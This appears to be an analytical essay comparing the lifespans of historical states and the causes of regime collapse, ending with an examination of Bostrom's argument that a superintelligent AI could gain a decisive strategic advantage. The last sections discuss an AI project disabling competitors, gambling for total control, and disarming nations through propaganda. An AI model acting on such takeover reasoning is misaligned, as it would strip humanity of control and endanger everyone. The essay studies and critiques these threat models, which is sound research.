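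In a 2011 paper, Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires from before 600 CE and found a mean duration of about 220 years. According to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, the durations fit a pattern in which the hazard rate, the chance that a surviving empire ends in a given year, is constant. An empire that has lasted 300 years is therefore as likely to end in the next year as a new one.

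In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) reached the same conclusion from 168 empires, which lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. His statistical test did not reject a constant hazard rate, though he notes that this does not prove the rate is constant. The test was also lenient because he had fitted the curve's only parameter to the same data.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A state that survives its first two centuries still faces a high risk every year, but the risk stops growing, so a few states last far longer than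 the rest.

Part of this disagreement might come from when each study starts counting an empire's age. Arbesman used Taagepera's data, in which an empire's duration begins when it reaches half of its full size. By then it may have existed for decades, so the data would leave out the safer early years that Scheffer and colleagues found. But Ciliberti counted from each empire's founding and still found no effect of age. States that failed within a few years may also be missing from the historical record, which would make young states look safer than they were. Scheffer and colleagues got similar results from a second database, which covers 291 polities, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). However, both databases might have the same gap.

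An empire's size is a poor guide to when it will end. Ciliberti measured size roughly, by counting the modern countries within an empire's borders, and found that empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum and stayed there until they ended. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably first. Roman and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of rise, peak and decline to fourteen empires, but they first removed some abrupt drops as implausible. One of these was Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, which was largely real because Brazil became independent in 1822.

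### Why the averages differ

*The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025) quotes a higher average from *Goliath's Curse*, a book by Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors. Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, but only 155 years for the largest states, those of more than a million square kilometres.

The figures of 130 and 220 years differ mostly because the first is a median and the second is a mean. Arbesman's 41 empires, as listed in Discover Magazine, have a median lifespan of 130 years, the same as Taagepera's median. A few very long-lived empires raise the mean, especially Elam, in what is now south-western Iran, which is listed as lasting 1,000 years.

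State size explains much of the remaining difference between Taagepera's and Kemp's figures. Taagepera studied only large polities, and his result is close to Kemp's 155 years for the largest states, while Kemp's higher figure includes many small ones. Taagepera reported that durability does not seem to depend on size, but he was comparing large polities with each other. The shortest-lived small states are also the most likely to have left no trace, so the true average for small states may be lower than 326 years.

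Researchers also disagree about when a state has ended. Taagepera treats successive regimes as one polity if they held much the same territory without a long gap. By his count, today's Russia is the same polity as the tsars' empire and the Soviet Union, and by 1995 it had spent 330 years above half its maximum size. Counting each regime separately would give the Soviet Union 69 years. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) covers more than 440 states and counts anything from a change of dynasty to total collapse as the end of a state. A stricter version counts only a loss of independence that lasts more than 25 years, according to CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Kemp worked on the dataset.

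Even the end of a famous empire can be hard to date. Crusaders captured Constantinople in 1204 and divided up the Byzantine Empire, Byzantine rulers retook the city in 1261, and the Ottomans conquered it in 1453. Choosing 1204 instead of 1453 makes the empire's duration about 250 years shorter. Because every entry depends on choices like this, I would not read much into a fifty-year difference between two averages.

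### From centuries to a million years

Bostrom's "perpetually stable" singleton would be far from anything in the historical record. If the hazard rate is constant and the mean lifespan of a state is 220 years, the chance of ending in any one year is 1 in 220, or about 0.45 per cent, and the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*t*/220). Half of all such states end within 152 years. About one in 94 lasts 1,000 years, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 2 in 100 billion billion.

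Even a million years falls short of "perpetually". An even chance of lasting that long would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.44 million, some 6,560 times lower than 1 in 220. The other averages change this factor, but not enough to matter much.

| Sample | Mean lifespan in years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Cut in yearly risk needed for an even chance of a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
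| Kemp's largest states | 155 | 0.2% | 9,310-fold |
| Arbesman's 41 empires | 220 | 1.1% | 6,560-fold |
| Ciliberti's 168 empires | 298 | 3.5% | 4,840-fold |
| Kemp's states of all sizes | 326 | 4.7% | 4,430-fold |

A state could start with a higher risk and still last indefinitely if the risk kept falling fast enough. If it began at 1 in 220 and halved every century, for example, the state would have about a 52 per cent chance of never ending. But none of these studies found that the risk falls with age. At best it stays the same, and Scheffer and colleagues found that it rises before it levels off.

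These calculations extrapolate far beyond the data, which cover 5,000 years and include hardly any states that lasted more than 1,000 years. They also apply the survival pattern of past states to a future regime. Whether that pattern would hold for a superintelligent agent depends on why those states ended.

### Has any state really lasted?

Kilian also quotes Kemp's claim that "all states throughout history have eventually ended". Taken literally, this is false, since about 200 states exist today. A fairer version is that no state has kept control of a large territory for more than a few centuries, but several long-lived states make even that doubtful.

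China is the strongest example of lasting state control. Pines argues in *The everlasting empire* that the empire founded in 221 BCE lasted 2,132 years, until 1912, with its fundamental institutions intact. It survived rebellions, invasions and periods of foreign rule. Its survival did not depend on any one person ruling for a long time. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate, with half of them over within ten years.

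But for parts of that time China had more than one political centre, and after each such period someone reunified it with much the same structure, as Wang (2014) notes in *Ideology and the Longevity of the Chinese Empire*. After the Han dynasty fell, China was divided for most of the years between 220 and 589. No dynasty of the past two millennia lasted much more than 300 years. The idea of a single empire and the methods for running one survived the periods of division, but during those periods nobody could bind all of the country's rulers, and they fought one another.

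In Ciliberti's data, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India each lasted around 2,000 years, and the Republic of Venice lasted just over 1,000. Kemp left Elam and Venice out of his database. He excluded polities whose dates were too uncertain or that were not clearly states. Venice governed itself for about a millennium, but it was a city with overseas possessions, surrounded throughout by larger powers. The Byzantine Empire also lasted more than 1,000 years, though by 1453 it held little more than Constantinople and part of southern Greece.

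Japan's imperial family has reigned since at least the sixth century, but for much of that time its emperors had almost no power. Under the Tokugawa shogunate, they performed ceremonies in Kyoto while the shogun ruled from Edo. The family's long reign is therefore a poor example of lasting control, and it may have survived partly because nobody needed to overthrow it to rule.

Chance could also explain why a few states lasted very long, even if they had no special protection against collapse. If empires faced a constant risk of collapse and lasted 298 years on average, about six of Ciliberti's 168 should have lasted at least 1,000 years, and he lists five that did. The two that lasted about 2,000 years are harder to explain by chance, since the expected number is only 0.2, but the dates for Elam, one of the two, are especially doubtful.

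The fairer version of the claim therefore holds for unbroken control of a large territory, if "a few centuries" can mean as many as seven. The Parthian and Sassanid empires of Iran lasted that long together, and Taagepera counts them as one polity despite the change of dynasty.

### Fewer and larger states

States have grown larger over time but have not lasted longer. Bostrom thinks the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states to international organizations points towards a singleton. Taagepera quantified a similar trend by calculating the world's "effective number" of polities, a measure of how divided it is. He squared each polity's share of the land, added up the squares and divided 1 by the total. The result is 4 for four equal states, but also for one state with half the land and a multitude of tiny ones sharing the rest, so it can be low even when there are many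 independent powers.

By this measure, the world had perhaps a million effective polities before the first states formed and 24 by 1995. Taagepera fitted a curve on which the number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. The same method applied to population gives about 4300, and a model combining the two gives roughly 4000. He thought a world state was highly unlikely to appear, even briefly, before about 2600.

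Earlier researchers had expected a world state much sooner. In 1967, Raoul Naroll saw an even chance of one by 2200, but he assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991. Taagepera concluded from this that one should not assume "that what is, is bound to remain", and he called his own extrapolation highly speculative because he had no model of what drives the trend.

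The recent figures also give some reason to doubt the trend towards a single state. The effective number of states by area was lowest in 1925, at 9, when the British Empire was near its peak, and had more than doubled by 1995. By population, it was already down to about 5 around the year 100, when Rome and Han China were both flourishing, and was 15 in 1995. Much of the apparent progress towards a single state came from states claiming deserts, steppe and tundra where few people lived. No unclaimed land is left outside Antarctica, so any larger state would have to absorb others by conquest or agreement.

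*Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a succession of leading powers in the modern system of states: the Dutch in the seventeenth century, the British in the nineteenth and the Americans in the twentieth. None has so far turned its lead into an empire over the other major powers. But each was larger relative to the system than the one before, and international organizations have become more important since the Napoleonic Wars, so the trend towards a global state may be continuing by means other than empire.

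The land area of the world's largest polity grew about 140-fold between the first unification of Egypt and the peak of the British Empire. Writing, cavalry, provincial bureaucracy and the telegraph all helped rulers govern more land from one place. Over the same period, the typical duration of a large polity did not change.

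## Why did central control not last?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives four reasons why governments have been unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change that favours new values, and internal rebellion. The paper is mainly about whether AI could keep an institution going for millions of years, and the list is not meant to be complete. The economist Ronald Wintrobe suggested another reason, that frightened people tell a dictator what he wants to hear. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that control takes more resources and achieves less as a society becomes more complex.

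Most of the available numbers are about individual leaders, but a regime, meaning the group that governs and the rules it governs by, can survive its leader's fall. Nikita Khrushchev's party colleagues removed him in 1964, for example, and the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years.

### Rebellion from inside

Dictators who lose power against their will usually lose it to their own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths and constitutional handovers. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

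Svolik attributes this to a commitment problem. A dictator rarely has enough soldiers, money and officials to rule alone, so he promises allies a share of power. But no higher authority can enforce that promise. A central authority may therefore be able to enforce agreements among its subjects but not its own agreement with the people who carry out its orders. The allies' main protection is the threat to replace the dictator.

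That threat is weaker against a ruler who takes power in small steps. Allies who are unsure whether a revolt would succeed may let each step pass, until they are too weak to resist. If a ruler needed five such steps and had a 60 per cent chance of getting away with each, about one ruler in thirteen would succeed. Svolik likewise expects rulers whom no ally can threaten to be rare, but to appear in every kind of dictatorship. Such rulers usually lose power for reasons other than a revolt by their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi.

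Even a popular uprising may need help from insiders. In December 1989, after riots in Timișoara, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. About 100,000 people came and demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. As the protests spread, the army stopped using force against the population, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that succeed because essential supporters join in or stand aside from rebellions that could defeat a loyal army. Romania's was the first kind, so counting it as a popular uprising understates how much rulers depend on their own side.

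Many rebellions replace one central authority with another. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of autocratic regime changes bring a new autocracy. Central control itself is more likely to end when no successor can win outright, as happened to the Mongols after Möngke's brothers went to war.

### Rivals abroad

Invasion can end a regime that faces no serious opposition at home. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec Empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Foreign intervention accounts for only 5 per cent of the cases in Svolik's count, but the count begins in 1946, and conquest has been unusually rare since. The share would be much higher in a similar count for China in the third century BCE, when Qin conquered six states in ten years.

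Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier. In extracts published in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he describes a dilemma for totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life. If such a state cuts itself off, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. If it keeps up with them, it has to expose its future leaders to outside influences that may demoralize them. Tokugawa Japan was not totalitarian, but it cut itself off and had fallen too far behind to resist the American warships when they arrived.

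Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government would have no foreign rivals. They add that such a government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so the fact that none exists yet is little evidence about the future. Foreign intervention could not end a world government's control while it held together, but if it split, as the Mongol Empire did, its parts would be foreign powers to one another.

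### When the ruler dies

When a ruler dies, power passes to someone who may want different things. Caplan calls succession "the key to longevity" for totalitarian states. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes his argument that these regimes ended either through military defeat or because new leaders relaxed them. After Stalin died in 1953, Khrushchev reduced the terror. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Caplan has estimated an 80 per cent chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

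Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, used databases of political leaders to estimate how a leader's age affects the chance of losing power, and then calculated what would happen if leaders did not age. The average dictator would rule for only about four more years, on top of roughly twelve, because most dictators lose power to the people around them before old age becomes a problem.

Emperors' reigns also suggest that age had a limited effect. Half of China's emperors were gone within ten years, and Haywood and colleagues found that an emperor's age at accession did not affect how long he ruled. If old age had ended most reigns, men who started late would have had shorter ones. *Brittle power* (Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood, 2007) reports the same constant risk among Roman emperors. Violence explains much of the Roman pattern, since 62 per cent of the emperors from Augustus to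 Theodosius died violently (Georgia Tech, 2020).

Caplan and Sandberg may both be right, because we can learn little about the most secure rulers from an average. The invented figures below give the same averages as Sandberg's estimate.

| Type of ruler | Share of rulers | Years in power | Years in power without ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by rivals | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| Secure until death | 10% | 30 | 70 |
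| All rulers | 100% | 12 | 16 |

Ending ageing adds only four years to the average reign but forty to the reign of each secure ruler, who still eventually dies from an accident or disease. Stalin and Mao were secure rulers, so a small average effect is compatible with Caplan's view of the Soviet Union and China.

Real tenures are lopsided too. The median dictator in Svolik's data held power for about three and a half years, and the longest-serving for nearly fifty. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that personalist leaders, who hold power without depending on a party or an army command, mostly die in office once they have ruled for twenty years. Secure rulers may also be getting more common. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders still average about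 55. He attributes the rise mainly to longer lives and a lower risk of removal. If he is right, ending ageing would add more than four years to the average rule of today's dictators.

Regimes usually survive a leader's death, at least at first. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz conclude in *When Dictators Die* that death in office rarely creates an opening for regime change. In 87 per cent of all 79 cases between 1946 and 2012, the regime was still in place through the following year, compared with 43 per cent after all other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over. Someone else took over instead, yet Good Authority describes the transition as "remarkably unremarkable". The people around a dead ruler often owe their positions to the regime, so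 they have a strong reason to preserve it. In Guinea, however, the army seized power after President Sékou Touré died in 1984, before his party had settled the succession, then dissolved the party and abolished the constitution.

The gap between 87 and 43 per cent exaggerates how harmless a dictator's death is to the regime. The other exits include civil wars and invasions, which are often fought to destroy the regime, and a dictator who dies in office has usually dealt with his most dangerous opponents already. Comparing successful and failed assassination attempts is fairer, because whether the target dies is partly luck. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008) describes research by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a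 failed attempt.

One year is also a short time to judge a succession. Three Soviet leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985. The Communist Party was still in power a year after each death, so by this measure the regime survived all three. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power after the last death, and his reforms helped end the Soviet Union six years later.

A leader's death can change what a government does even when the regime survives. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth shifts unusually often after them, the change of leader is probably responsible. Growth did shift after the deaths of autocrats, but not after those of democratic leaders. A one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed growth by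 about 1.5 percentage points a year. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars, though wars were too rare for a good test.

It is less clear that successors tend to be milder, though Caplan's two main cases suggest they do. One explanation, from Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, is that the first dictator gets rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as he is, which leaves only milder candidates. But the historian Joseph Torigian argues that Khrushchev and Deng won power through intrigue and promises, according to the podcast Horns of a Dilemma. If so, nobody chose them for their reforms, and less reform-minded rivals might have won. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, and the regime has kept control.

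### New technologies and new values

A new technology can spread values that a ruler opposes, or strengthen the people who hold them. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread in sixteenth-century Europe. Emperor Charles V tried to keep the Holy Roman Empire Catholic, but enough German princes became Protestant to resist him. In 1555, the year before he abdicated, he had to accept a settlement that let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory. Charles had lost control of religion, then one of the most important things a ruler could try to control, without being overthrown.

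Printing can also strengthen a central government. China had it centuries before Europe did, and its rulers used it to publish the Confucian classics that candidates for office had to study. Finnveden and colleagues argue that new values threaten a ruler only when rival groups are so evenly matched that a small advantage can decide the contest. Charles V depended on princes with their own armies, so a small advantage mattered. A ruler far stronger than everyone else could adopt the invention and suppress the new values.

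New values are the hardest of the six causes to measure because they remove rulers through rebels, invaders or successors. A count such as Svolik's records how a ruler was removed, but not the change in values that led to it.

### What rulers are not told

Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power a ruler has over people, the more reason they have to pretend to support him, and the less he can learn about who really supports him.

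Suppose 60 of a ruler's 100 officials are loyal and 40 would join a coup. He asks each of them, and all 100 say they are loyal, because anyone who admitted otherwise would lose his job or worse. If the ruler knew who the 40 were, he could win them over for 4 coins each, or 160 in total. Since he doesn't, he has to pay all 100, which costs 400. Punishing disloyalty more harshly would not help him find the 40, because it would give them even more reason to lie.

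The same fear distorts what a ruler knows about the country. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Egorov and Sonin, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, count the Great Leap Forward among the disasters that dictatorships tend to produce, along with Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. In their view, such disasters typically require both a miscalculation by the ruler and a system in which better-informed subordinates can't prevent it.

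The Chinese regime survived its bad information and is still in power, but bad information led Hitler into a war that destroyed his regime. Ceaușescu probably would not have called his rally if he had known how the crowd would react. Hitler's and Ceaușescu's ignorance gave others an opportunity to remove them, so this cause overlaps with those above and nobody can assign it a separate percentage.

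Secrecy also harms the ruler's allies, who cannot easily see whether he is preparing to move against them. Svolik argues that committees with fixed rules and regular meetings help by letting the allies check whether the ruler is keeping to the agreement. He credits such committees with making China's leadership politics more orderly after Deng's reforms. They can prevent coups that start from a misunderstanding, but they do not give ordinary people a safe way to complain.

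### The cost of size

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, laws and layers of administration. The early additions bring large benefits because they deal with the easiest problems. Later ones take more resources and bring smaller benefits, until people would be better off without them. A drought or an invasion that the society could once have survived may then break it up.

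Rome was one of his main examples. After seizing the treasury of Macedonia in 167 BCE, the Romans stopped collecting their direct tax from citizens because conquest was paying for itself. Once no rich neighbours remained within reach, the empire had to pay for its army and officials mostly out of each year's harvest. Emperors covered shortfalls by putting less silver in the coins, which were almost pure under Augustus but contained less than 5 per cent silver by about 270 CE. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them, and some farmers abandoned their land.

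Size also puts more people between a ruler and the ruled. If each person can supervise ten others, 1,000 people need three levels of supervision and a million need six. The difficulty is lost accuracy rather than supervisors' wages, because the proportion of supervisors hardly changes. If each level passes on 90 per cent of an order accurately, 73 per cent of it survives three levels and only 53 per cent survives six. Reports lose accuracy in the same way on their way up, and people may also lie in them.

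The evidence that large states are less durable is mixed. Kemp found that the largest states had much shorter lives than states in general, but Taagepera found no such link among the large polities he studied. Size is also only a rough guide to complexity, which is the subject of Tainter's argument. The Mongol Empire was enormous and had a fairly simple administration, yet it broke up within a few generations.

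A more direct test would be whether societies find each successive crisis harder to overcome. Resilience describes a possible case, the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States. They went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before. That pattern fits Tainter's argument, but soil exhaustion or growing inequality could also produce it.

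### Human limits or extraction?

Finnveden and colleagues think past instability is weak evidence about the future, because it arose from conditions that could change. Many of these conditions are human limits. Rulers grow old, soldiers and officials have aims of their own, and frightened people lie. The researchers think a regime could last far longer if it did not depend on such people. Other conditions, such as foreign rivals and new technologies, would in their view matter much less to a government that was already dominant everywhere.

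Kemp offers a different reading in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), arguing that states built on domination, which he calls "Goliaths", "contain the seeds of their own demise". As Kilian summarizes the book, such states arose where rulers could seize stored grain and livestock, monopolize weapons and prevent people from leaving. The ruling elite then lived on what it took from everyone else. According to Publishers Weekly's review (2025), Kemp thinks members of the elite then compete for a limited number of high positions, which leads to coups, rebellions, mismanaged resources and a failure to deal with environmental problems. Kemp calls this process "diminishing returns on extraction". A ruler's death or an invasion may then end a state that extraction has already weakened.

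Some of Kemp's evidence shows that extraction harmed people, but not that it destroyed states. After the western Roman Empire fell, people ate better and grew taller, which suggests that the empire had been taking a great deal from them. But it might have taken just as much in the centuries when it was strong. Çatalhöyük, a large prehistoric settlement in what is now Turkey, is stronger evidence, because people began leaving soon after signs of a new elite appeared. But it was only one settlement, and archaeologists can't be sure why people left.

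Kemp's own statistical work has not settled the question either. He and his colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rises for about two centuries, as one would expect if the damage from extraction builds up. They named inequality, extraction and elite conflict as possible reasons, alongside environmental damage and disease, but had not yet tested them. Ciliberti found no such rise. Even if the risk does rise, human limits could explain it, for instance if officials get better at hiding their failures as a regime ages.

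A better test would compare states that had similar neighbours, technology and rules of succession but took different amounts from their subjects. If Kemp is right, the more extractive states should have ended sooner. Researchers could estimate extraction from tax records, house sizes and skeleton heights. They would have to use evidence from well before each state's final crisis, because a crisis can itself make people poorer. An equally useful test would compare states that took similar amounts. If human limits were the main cause, those with more reliable successions and more loyal armies should have lasted longer.

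It is hard to tell whether central control failed because of rulers' human limits or because power and its profits were concentrated, since the same institutions often affected both. Venice lasted about a thousand years. Its leading families elected a doge for life, so his death seldom led to a fight over the succession. That should have helped Venice last if human limits were the problem. The same arrangement also spread power and its profits among many families, which should have helped too if Kemp's argument is right.

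The Ottoman sultans tried to create soldiers with no interests of their own. They took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained them as Janissaries, an elite infantry that at first was not allowed to marry. Over time the Janissaries won the right to marry, went into trade and defended their privileges. In 1622 they overthrew Sultan Osman II, who was planning to replace them, and he was killed soon afterwards. One could call this a failure of human loyalty, or a fight within the elite over wealth taken from the population.

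No past regime took a great deal from its subjects while relying on enforcers who wanted nothing for themselves, so history cannot completely separate the two readings. Evidence from past states can show whether extraction makes a human elite more likely to destroy itself, but not whether extraction would be as dangerous without a human elite. Coups and rivalry for high positions require people with competing ambitions, so that part of Kemp's argument depends on human limits. Environmental damage does not require competing ambitions. The planners who drained the Aral Sea, for example, needed only subordinates who would carry out the plan.

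## Could a superintelligent agent gain more power than any state has had?

The British Empire at its largest held a little over a quarter of the world's land, and it still had powerful rivals. To become a singleton, a superintelligent agent would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether one AI project could get that far ahead, and whether it would then use its lead to suppress everyone else.

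Much depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes hours, days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any other project starts. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get far ahead. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible.

Copying the leader's discoveries helps competitors catch up. Bostrom compares them to cyclists sheltered from the wind by the rider in front. But a developer that falls too far behind, like a cyclist who drops out of the shelter, may be unable to use the leader's discoveries even after learning of them. The leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors.

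### Six technology races

To see how large leads usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
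| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The median lag is 20 months, but the figures depend on what counts as the same technology. In August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that used some fusion. Alan Shepard flew into space in May 1961, a month after Yuri Gagarin, but did not go into orbit. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth ten months after Gagarin's flight.

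Bostrom concludes that the leader in a race to develop a strategic technology is typically ahead by a few months to a few years. Spies, published research and the knowledge that the technology was possible helped followers catch up. AI might be more like a mathematical discovery, which needs no new factories and is easier to hide. Cryptographers at a British intelligence agency worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s. The agency kept the work completely secret, but academics found the same ideas independently only a few years later, in 1976 and 1978.

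None of these leads let one country dominate the world. A lead in AI could do so only if a few months matter more in AI than they did in rocketry.

### When six months might be enough

Bostrom gives an example of how a six-month lead could be enough for one AI project to take control. The leading project needs one year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches a "crossover point", when the system starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and it finishes three months later. A second project is six months behind, so when the leader finishes, the second is still three months short of its own crossover point. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable its competitors and make its control permanent.

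He also gives a simple equation for growth after the crossover point, which we can use to check how much a lead is worth. If *I* is the system's capability and *c* is the effort people put in, capability grows at the rate (*c* + *I*) × *I*. Before the crossover, capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, *I* equals *c*, and *t* months later *I* has grown by a factor of *x*/(1 − *x*), where *x* is 2^(*t*/18 − 1). The table compares two projects that follow this equation.

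| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader's capability relative to a project 1 month behind | 3 months behind | 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 15 | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 3.4 times |
| 17 | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 7.9 times |

The advantage is modest for most of the period and then grows very quickly. The equation gives infinite capability at 18 months, which is impossible. Bostrom says it would stop holding as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner. So the argument for a decisive lead depends on the last few weeks before growth slows, and nobody has evidence about those weeks.

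The follower also reaches each level of capability exactly six months after the leader, unless the leader stops it. A superintelligence that spent those months curing diseases would soon have an equal. The lead becomes permanent only if somebody uses it against the follower. In the nearest historical precedent, the country with the lead chose not to do this.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet test of August 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to get one. He describes two ways it could have tried to form a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Or it could have used its bombs as leverage in negotiations to create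 a United Nations with no vetoes and a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

In June 1946 the United States proposed a version of the bargain. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, called for an international agency to control uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the bombs first and work out controls afterwards.

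According to Bostrom, Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. Soviet scientists were also already working on a bomb, and inspections would have shown foreigners much of what a secretive country kept hidden. With the two proposals, the governments faced a commitment problem. Each was willing to disarm if the other went first, but neither could bind itself to follow.

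The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a first strike. The United States did neither, and a strike probably would not have worked. The country had only around ten atomic bombs in 1946 and around fifty in mid-1948. It had sent most of its army home, while Soviet troops were in central Europe. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

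American officials also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Leaders who expect to keep their advantage for several more years have less reason to take risks right away.

The monopoly was therefore probably not a decisive strategic advantage, at least until its last year or so. It shows that a state can be the only owner of the world's most powerful weapon and still be unable to make a rival accept its terms.

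### Would a machine hold back?

Bostrom lists several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it, and argues that each could be weaker for an AI.

States limit the risks they take for power partly because people's wants are bounded. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, because what it already has matters more to it than what it might add. An AI might value every extra unit equally. Suppose an agent controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and can take a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of gaining everything and a 95 per cent chance of losing all it has. If it values every unit equally, the gamble is worth five times what it has now. If it values resources by their square root, the gamble is worth half of what it has now, and it declines.

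But an agent that wants as much as possible would also decline to bid for power if it could be sure of getting 6 per cent through peaceful trade. Unbounded wants make a bid for power more likely only when peaceful alternatives are poor. Bostrom claims only that an AI need not have bounded wants, which doesn't rule out its developers giving it some.

Many people show caution by following rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, stopping when a result is good enough, or behaving as their role requires. An AI might lack these habits, but developers can try to instill them through training. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law over the company's own orders, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. If such training worked, the AI might hold back for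 much the same reasons as a law-abiding official.

Uncertainty also restrains people, since revolutions often fail to bring what their leaders promised. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might see its situation more clearly. But it would still need to find out what its rivals were hiding. Better reasoning would not have told the Central Intelligence Agency when a Soviet bomb would be ready if the necessary facts had stayed secret. An AI might, however, be much better than people at uncovering such secrets.

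Bostrom adds that conspirators have to fear being betrayed by each other, and that an AI acting as one agent would not.

Bostrom's last reason is that a takeover might do much less harm than conquering the world with atomic bombs, which would have killed enormous numbers of people. With a large enough technological lead, an agent might disarm all other countries without injuring anyone, or use extremely effective propaganda to persuade their populations to lay down their arms. Bostrom is not sure there would be a sound moral objection if the aim were a fair world government. However, only an agent that is already very far ahead could take over with so little harm. With a smaller lead, the harm would be closer to that of atomic conquest in 1946, so this reason cannot show that a modest lead would turn into a decisive one.

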